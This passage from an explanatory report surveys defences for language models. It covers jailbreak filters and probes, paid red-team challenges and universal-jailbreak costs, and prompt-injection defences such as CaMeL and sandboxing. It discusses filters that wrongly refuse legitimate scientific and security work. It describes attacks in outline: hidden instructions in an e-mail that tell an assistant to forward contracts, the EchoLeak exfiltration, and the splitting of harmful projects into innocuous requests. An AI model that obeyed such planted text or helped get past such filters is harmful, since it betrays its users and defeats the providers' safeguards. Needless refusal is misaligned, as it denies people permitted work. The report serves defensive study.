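The observer has to train a classifier for each topic in advance and does not learn what anybody wrote. The result is still worrying because the observer needs no account, sends no queries and leaves no trace in the provider's log, so rate limits and monitoring cannot help.

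OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, which the customer's software ignores, and Mistral introduced a similar measure. Microsoft said its change reduced the attack to a level it no longer considered a practical risk. The researchers tested random padding, sending several tokens at once and inserting dummy packets. Each made the classifier less accurate, but none made the attack impossible. Padding uses some extra bandwidth, and sending tokens in groups makes the text appear in bursts. A deployer with especially sensitive users can turn streaming off. This hides the timing of the pieces but not the approximate length of the answer, and users have to wait for the whole answer.

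## How well do runtime filters stop harmful requests to a language model?

Providers first train the model to refuse requests for harmful content, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. Hidden scores, sealed reasoning and padded packets do not prevent the model from producing such content. Trained refusal needs no extra computing at run time, but it is a weak defence on its own.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared refusal training with filters on a sample of prompts that people had written to get weapons information out of Claude. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a version of the model with no refusal training, and about 14% against the ordinary version. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because participants had changed the meaning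 of their questions to get them past the filters.

One likely reason for the weakness is that the same weights have to produce both refusals and the behaviour customers want, including obedience to oddly worded instructions. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or detector used only to decide whether to block an exchange. When a new danger appears, the provider can also retrain the classifier without changing the model on which customers have built their products.

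### Where a filter can go

Blocking a request at the input filter saves the compute needed to generate an answer, but the filter has to predict from the request what the answer would contain.

Because most services stream the answer, an output filter has to assess unfinished text. In Sharma and colleagues' system, a classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops once the estimate passes a threshold. If three successive estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer ends at the second token. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the service has to stop promptly. During one test, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer, and one participant briefly seemed to have beaten the whole system.

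An exchange filter reads the request and the answer together, because an answer such as "Yes, the second one works better" cannot be understood without the question. This filter is harder to mislead than one that reads only the output, but it has to process more text.

A linear probe uses the main model's internal activity. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies the activations a by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

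p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

A probe reads activations that the model has to calculate anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a medium-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe to it, so a deployer who uses the model through an API depends on the provider for this kind of filter.

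A probe can give a single odd token a very high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in operation. If one token scores 8 and the 15 around it score −2, the average is −1.4, or a probability of 20%. The odd token alone would give more than 99.9%. They also adjusted the training so that it did not penalise the probe for rating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

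### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, a cheap check examines every request and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. If the cheap check costs c₁ per request, the expensive one c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂.

Suppose that the expensive check costs $3 per thousand requests and the cheap one $1. A cascade that runs the cheap check on every request and passes 10% to the expensive one costs $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.30 per thousand, and the cheap check accounts for 77% of that. To save much more, the provider needs a cheaper first stage. If a probe that costs practically nothing passes on 5.5% of requests, the total falls to 0.055 × $3, or about 17 cents per thousand. The dollar amounts are invented, but the ratios and shares match two cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built, the second of which cost about an eighth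 as much as the first.

A cascade cannot stop an attack that its low-compute first check lets through. If that check sends 98% of harmful requests to the more compute-intensive second check, which detects 95% of those, the cascade stops about 93%. The provider therefore sets the first check to flag far more requests than the provider wants to block. This does little harm to honest users, whose requests still go through if the second check finds nothing wrong.

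### Turning written rules into a filter

Anthropic builds its filters from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The permitted categories help the classifier learn that the danger lies in certain weapons rather than in chemistry as a whole.

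A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category and then writes answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless requests, which Anthropic got from contractors, not customers, and train the classifiers on all of these examples. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

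Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part. They had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the great majority of harmful requests in a field. Such a method would be especially useful to a novice, who needs help with many steps and cannot tell which answers are wrong.

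The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, but none matched the unprotected model's full detail on more than five. The researchers think the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading, for example with long answers that earned points for irrelevant detail.

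The prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block requests about chemical weapons and tested it on what Anthropic says were 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% for Claude alone to 4.4% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more computation.

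These results do not show that any one version both withstood human attackers and had a low refusal rate. The 183 people attacked the prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the version with the low refusal rate had been tested only on prompts generated by a program.

A public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 was a better test of a filter for chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the chemistry. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, which it would not do during a real attack.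 Both conditions helped the participants, but they still got past the filter within a week, working for prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid attackers, who again tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. The researchers counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table shows how much computation each design uses relative to the original.

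| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange filters | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every answer and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier, and the final decision weights their scores almost equally. This works better than two separate classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this design without finding a method that got the model to answer all eight questions. If the original filters cost about as much as those of 2025, the new ones add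 less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

The fall in cost is the most convincing of these results. The improvement in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, which would be worse than the original design's rate. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. They report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange filters, using automated tools and considerable effort.

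Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from changes other than the new design, such as new thresholds. They measured the 0.05% in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the filters classify real traffic without blocking anything.

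A jailbreak that gets past the filters may also make the model less capable. One method that defeated the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult multiple-choice science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Guessing would score 25%. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

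*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to separate from legitimate work than requests about nerve agents. The probes examine only the input, and the main difficulty was its length, since Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a 100-token request in a million tokens of code has one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. That probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long inputs.

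A better probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3% of these attacks, although the team had trained it only on short inputs. Training on long inputs would have cost 22 times as much. The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test material | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
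|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations, wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long inputs, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests reworded by a language model, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

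The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. A cascade of the two had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error are wide. The team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question as less serious than either. A company that sells mainly to security staff would presumably give more weight to false alarms on security questions.

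Google now uses probes of this kind in its public Gemini services. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the last row of the table supports this.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacks companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a universal jailbreak for every system tested, though the effort required varied widely. In tests of biological misuse, a jailbreak that was already public broke one leading system in ten minutes. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours of expert work and a new method, about 40 times the effort. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It measured whether the models complied, which does not show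 that a novice could use the answers.

Strong protection still covers only a few kinds of harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of UK AISI puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

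Cyber safeguards have improved since then, at least at OpenAI. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in long tasks with tools, as dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Experts took six hours to find it, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's fix. Future jailbreaks may take experts less effort, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

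For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it costs to find jailbreaks for four models. It ran several hundred thousand prompts, automatically combining known jailbreak techniques, and called a method universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, finding a method that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

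FAR.AI does not claim that those two models are secure, since it left out some attacks and a skilled person can find more than its program did. That caution was justified, because a jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI considers Astra capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, so a jailbreak could do unusual damage. The company combines trained refusals, classifiers and later review of the traffic. Since GPT-5.6, some of the classifiers have used the model's activations.

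OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the improvement holds over longer tasks, and that the company ran new automated attacks and repeated old ones to check whether earlier weaknesses had returned.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a fixed set of attacks. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's refusals, so the complete system should do better, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

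### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

All these tests measure whether a model will answer a forbidden question. Someone with enough knowledge can instead split a harmful project into questions that many students and engineers also ask. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks one message at a time has no good reason to block any of them.

A monitor that evaluates a whole sequence of requests can combine weak evidence from each one. Suppose one project in 100,000 is malicious, and each request is twice as likely to appear in a malicious project as in an honest one. After one request, the probability that the project is malicious is about 1 in 50,000. After ten, the odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability is about 1%, rising to 91% after 20 requests.

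This calculation assumes that every request adds new evidence, which is often not the case. A vaccine researcher may have reason to send the same 20 questions as someone planning an attack. Once the monitor has established that the user works on dangerous viruses, more questions about those viruses reveal little about the user's intentions. The monitor then needs other evidence, such as an interest in avoiding detection or confirmation of where the user works.

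Sequence monitoring also takes more computing. For a conversation of n messages, a monitor that rereads the entire conversation after each message processes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2 messages, which is 210 when n is 20. The service can avoid most of this work by storing earlier calculations or keeping a short running summary, though a summary may omit details that matter later.

In Google's results, both detectors missed a substantial share of the conversations that turned malicious and flagged many similar conversations that stayed harmless. Judging from the percentages, there were only 61 of these harmless conversations, so the false-alarm figures are rough. The malicious conversations were easier to recognise than a project split carefully into separate requests, because each eventually contained an openly malicious request.

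An attacker can split a harmful request across several conversations. OpenAI now monitors accounts it considers high-risk across conversations, and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of doubtful requests from them. Limiting these measures to high-risk accounts reduces the cost and the number of honest users affected. But OpenAI first has to recognise an account as risky, and its announcement gives no detection rate. The attacker can also divide the work among several accounts or providers, as in copying campaigns.

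### Is a higher cost enough?

Advocates of filters see them, like graded access, as a way to give defenders time rather than to stop every attacker. UK AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Sharma and colleagues add that a complicated weapon requires many correct steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten necessary steps, and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time.

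There is good evidence, some of it from outsiders, that filters make attacks harder. UK AISI's 40-fold increase and FAR.AI's gap between $58 and more than $14,000 both show that a well-defended model takes far more effort to break than a poorly defended one. That should deter someone who is curious, impatient or unskilled. Most of these tests also did not account for providers closing attackers' accounts, which would make attacks harder still.

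There is equally good evidence that a determined attacker still succeeds. UK AISI broke every system it tested, and its experts needed only hours to break the best-protected ones. An organised criminal group could easily afford $14,000. The calculation with ten steps is not very reassuring against a universal jailbreak, because a method that works for one step will probably work for the next.

Counting only universal jailbreaks also makes filters look better than they are. Willison objected in 2025 that a method that got the model to answer just some of Anthropic's ten questions would already reveal a worrying gap. A capable attacker may need help with only one step. Officials take partial failures seriously, if AI Frontiers is right that the US government shut down Claude Fable 5 in June because of an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks.

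An attacker whose request is refused can also turn to a poorly defended model or one with public weights. None of these studies measures how many attackers gave up, found another tool or failed for other reasons, so nobody can yet say how much harm filters prevent by making attacks harder.

### The people who get blocked

Average refusal rates understate the burden on legitimate work. At 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. Since real attacks are rare, most of the blocked requests may well come from honest users. Filters also block some kinds of legitimate work more often than others. If laboratory biology made up 0.5% of traffic and accounted for all the blocks, the filter would refuse one in ten biology requests.

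The companies' own results suggest that the burden of false alarms falls more heavily on scientific and security questions. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. When they applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic on Claude's website. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe by itself, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than their classifiers did. For security, the clearest evidence is Google's figures of 7% to 20% for harmless questions and conversations, although the team deliberately chose difficult examples.

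OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding needless refusals, but it bases this on difficult requests in general, so the claim is compatible with the company's expectation that Astra's safeguards will interrupt some security work.

Trusted access does not help a biology student or an unpaid software maintainer who never applies for it. A provider could measure the burden on such people by having specialists review a sample of blocked requests from each field, and publish the result next to its figure for all traffic.

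## What protects a model that reads untrusted text and uses tools?

Jailbreak filters guard against malicious users, but in a prompt injection the user is honest and the attack is in something the model reads for them. Suppose Maya asks her e-mail assistant to find Bob's address in her inbox and send him the meeting minutes. A message from a stranger in the inbox contains a line, in white text on a white background, that tells AI assistants to forward Maya's contracts to an outside address. The assistant can comply because it can search her mail and send messages, and Maya may never see the line.

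### Instructions and data in one stream

The problem resembles an older one in websites that query databases in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's search term straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

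In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Developers can mark some of the text as data, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary. He thinks there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL, and a developer who expects one might install a filter and then connect the model to powerful tools.

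He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The developer should assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can call, and should not use a language model if that risk is unacceptable.

### What an attacker needs to steal data

To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs a model that reads text they can write, has access to private data, and can send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Maya's assistant has all three. If it could read her mail but only show her the answer as plain text, the stranger's line might produce a strange answer, but the assistant couldn't send the contracts out. Other kinds of damage don't require all three conditions. The planted PDF that made Claude delete a user's files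 needed neither private data nor a way to send data out, because the model could run commands.

The route by which data leaks can be hard to recognise. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's e-mails and files. Copilot could not send e-mail by itself, but an outsider who sent an employee a suitable message could make it put confidential details into a link in a later answer. The chat window then opened the link without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's injection detector, a filter that removed links and a list of approved sites.

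Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before the details became public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft also reportedly began stripping embedded images and some links from incoming material, and letting customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. This restriction makes Copilot less useful, since some of those messages contain answers employees need.

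Prompt injections can come from companies as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud did this as part of its measures against abuse, and says it will stop. Even if it does, an agent's owner still has to assume that any website may try the same thing.

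### Helping the model recognise an injection

One family of defences is meant to help the model, or a separate detector, recognise planted instructions. The simplest method is to mark untrusted text, for example with special tags, and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. Developers can go further by training the model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the deployer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a tool returns. The developer trains the model on examples in which these instructions conflict and rewards it for obeying the higher-ranking source.

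A detector works outside the model. PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard are small classifiers that check each tool result before the model reads it. DataFilter is a language model that rewrites the result without the suspicious instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid them.

In 2025, adaptive attacks defeated most published defences of this kind. Nasr and colleagues defeated Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and all eight defences failed in another comparison, cited in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). A filter can still stop people who reuse old attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a language model that cleaned tool results and found that a noticeable share of attacks got through only when another model reworked them over ten rounds to evade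 that defence.

Providers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table combines Anthropic's published results for its Chrome extension with figures from later system cards. The system card figures come from VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

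| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 8.0%, or 1.4% with the newest safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
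| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | About 31% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content | 3.77% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The coding figure rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8, probably more because the test was harder than because the model was weaker. Success rates also depend heavily on where an attack arrives. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time when it addressed GPT-5.6 Sol directly in the chat, roughly 1/75 of the rate for hidden instructions.

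The screen-operating test shows why the success rate for a single attempt can mislead. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would succeed about 95% of the time within 15 attempts. The actual success rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. An attacker does not need to break the hard ones, because someone who sends the same message to 100,000 inboxes would break into 100 of them even if it worked on only 0.1% of the assistants.

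The result for Opus 5 is the best evidence so far that training can work. Zero successes in 129 scenarios are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are typical of what attackers do. Anthropic ran these tests on its own software, and the Gray Swan figure shows that attacks on the same model still succeed elsewhere. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be completely solved.

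### CaMeL, step by step

The other family of defences is designed to limit what happens if an attacker deceives the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works with a task much like Maya's.

Maya's request first goes to a planner, a language model that sees her words and a description of the tools but none of her mail. It writes a short program:

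```
messages = search_inbox("Bob")
minutes  = open_file("minutes of today's meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's e-mail address?", messages)
send_email(address, minutes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software without a language model, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and passes them to the reader, a second language model that has no tools. The stranger's line may well cause the reader to try to forward the contracts, but the reader can only return text, which the interpreter stores under the name "address". The interpreter never passes that text to the planner, so the text cannot add a step to the program.

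The stranger's message could also give no orders and just present the stranger's address as Bob's new one. The reader, working as intended, would return that address, and the program would send the minutes to the wrong person without deviating from the plan.

CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter copies these labels to anything it computes from that value. Here, the label on "address" shows that it came from the inbox, which outsiders can write to. The label on the minutes allows only the people at the meeting to read them.

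Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a few lines of code that check the labels. The policy for sending e-mail might require that Maya supplied the recipient's address, or that the recipient already has permission to read the attached file. The stranger's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the message. If Maya had typed Bob's address into her request, the interpreter would have sent the message.

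The same policy also refuses when there is no attack and the inbox contains Bob's real address, because the label shows only where the address came from, not whether it is correct. A deployer can reduce such refusals by having the system accept addresses from Maya's contacts or ask her to confirm the address it found.

CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. If Maya asks for a summary of her inbox, the stranger can make the summary false. If her request depends on a condition, such as accepting an invitation only when the sender is a customer, untrusted text can affect which branch the program takes, although the planner wrote both branches.

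### What the protection costs in finished tasks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. They divided each task among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

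Most of that reduction came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers used the benchmark's standard attacks and caution that the result doesn't show GPT-5.5 could withstand stronger ones.

On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's reply before seeing it. CaMeL needed an added description of every tool's output format, and a plan still fails if the data contain something unexpected.

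They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so this loss comes entirely from planning in advance, and adding policies should increase it. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with policies, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. It completed 49, and its policies blocked at least 17 of the others. In the banking, messaging and travel tasks, it completed 21 of 57, or 37%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.2% for the same model without a defence on the same three groups of tasks. The two teams may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but a loss of this size would make many people switch the protection off. Stronger planners should narrow the gap, since 22 of the 97 plans failed because they did not do what the user had asked.

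CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't hold when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applications to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction among the applications, which the first agent fetched. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and also e-mailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers prove that a path for such an attack exists in practically every hierarchy of agents that reads untrusted data.

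Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving planner refers to the data only by name. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded, and task completion for the two strongest models was only 0.85 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

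### Simpler designs and later ones

Many products don't need a general assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to build more limited ones. All six follow the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
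|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A planner with tools handles untrusted text only by name, and a reader without tools sees it | Change the values the reader returns |
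| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the database query, but not the wording of the reply |

Suppose an assistant has to collect this month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file therefore cannot make the assistant collect other files. It can still be misclassified as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending a fake invoice.

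The patterns suit some products far better than others. A customer-service chatbot that only links to orders and settings pages can use the action selector and lose very little. An agent that writes software must read unfamiliar code and documentation before deciding what to do, so the researchers recommend only the dual-model pattern for it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

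Later systems try to recover some of the lost flexibility. CaMeLoT checks a plan before the interpreter runs it and returns a faulty plan to the planner with an explanation. It can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance, but the other six depend on facts available only during the run, for example who has access to a shared file.

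*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, which is difficult because these agents normally decide where to click by looking at it. The planner writes the whole program in advance, including branches for what the screen might show, and a separate model inspects each screenshot. Another system, CoDA, blocked every adaptive attack in the AgentDojo tests of *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), but the researchers gave it an ideal policy for every task. In a real product, somebody has to write those policies, and a careless one could undo the protection. Microsoft combines both families, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It marks untrusted text, runs a detector, and has developed FIDES, which controls where information may flow.

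### Permissions, sandboxes and network limits

A deployer can reduce the damage without redesigning the agent. David C recommends that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. No company would let a stranger send e-mail from an employee's account, so a model reading a stranger's message should not be able to either. The rule is easy to apply to an assistant that only sorts incoming mail, but harder to apply to Maya's, which has to read mail and send a file in the same task.

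Permissions can be limited to certain uses of a tool. The airline's assistant might be allowed to issue refunds only for the logged-in traveller's booking and only up to the price of the ticket. Ordinary code in the booking system should enforce both limits, because an attacker's text could override an instruction to the model.

A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a temporary virtual computer, in which the model can run commands on copies of a few files. If HiddenLayer's demonstration had run in a sandbox, the destructive command would have deleted only a copy. A sandbox does not control how the model uses the actions the deployer allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits e-mail, a deceived model can still send out confidential data in a plausible message.

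Limiting an agent's outbound network traffic blocks some of the routes by which data can leak. The deployer lists the sites that the agent may contact, and a firewall blocks the rest. Such a list can still fail. In EchoLeak, one of Microsoft's own approved services would fetch pages from any address on request, and so passed the data on. Operators therefore have to check what each approved site does with the requests it receives. Chat windows should not automatically load images or links from a model's answer.

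Passwords and keys do not belong in the model's input. The software that runs a tool can add the key when it makes the call and return only the result. A deceived model then cannot reveal the key, although it can still misuse the tool. Logs of failed tool calls can expose an attacker who is still refining an attack.

### Asking the user first

An agent can also ask for permission before it does something serious. Maya would probably refuse if asked to approve sending 40 contracts to an unfamiliar address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones.

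The rarity of malicious requests makes this worse. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user would see the first malicious one after about 200 days, having approved thousands of harmless ones. Asking less often makes each question more noticeable. Labels like CaMeL's can help, because they let the system ask only when untrusted data would determine a recipient, a payment or a deletion. The question should also show the exact recipient and files rather than the model's summary of them, because the attacker may already be influencing the model.

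Approval has to come from the user. In July 2026 the company Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude's extension waited for a click before it started one of nine built-in tasks but did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one. Manifold rated the flaw as more serious for users who had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude read the data silently. This was a conventional software flaw, and training the model to recognise injections would not have prevented it.

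### How the two families compare

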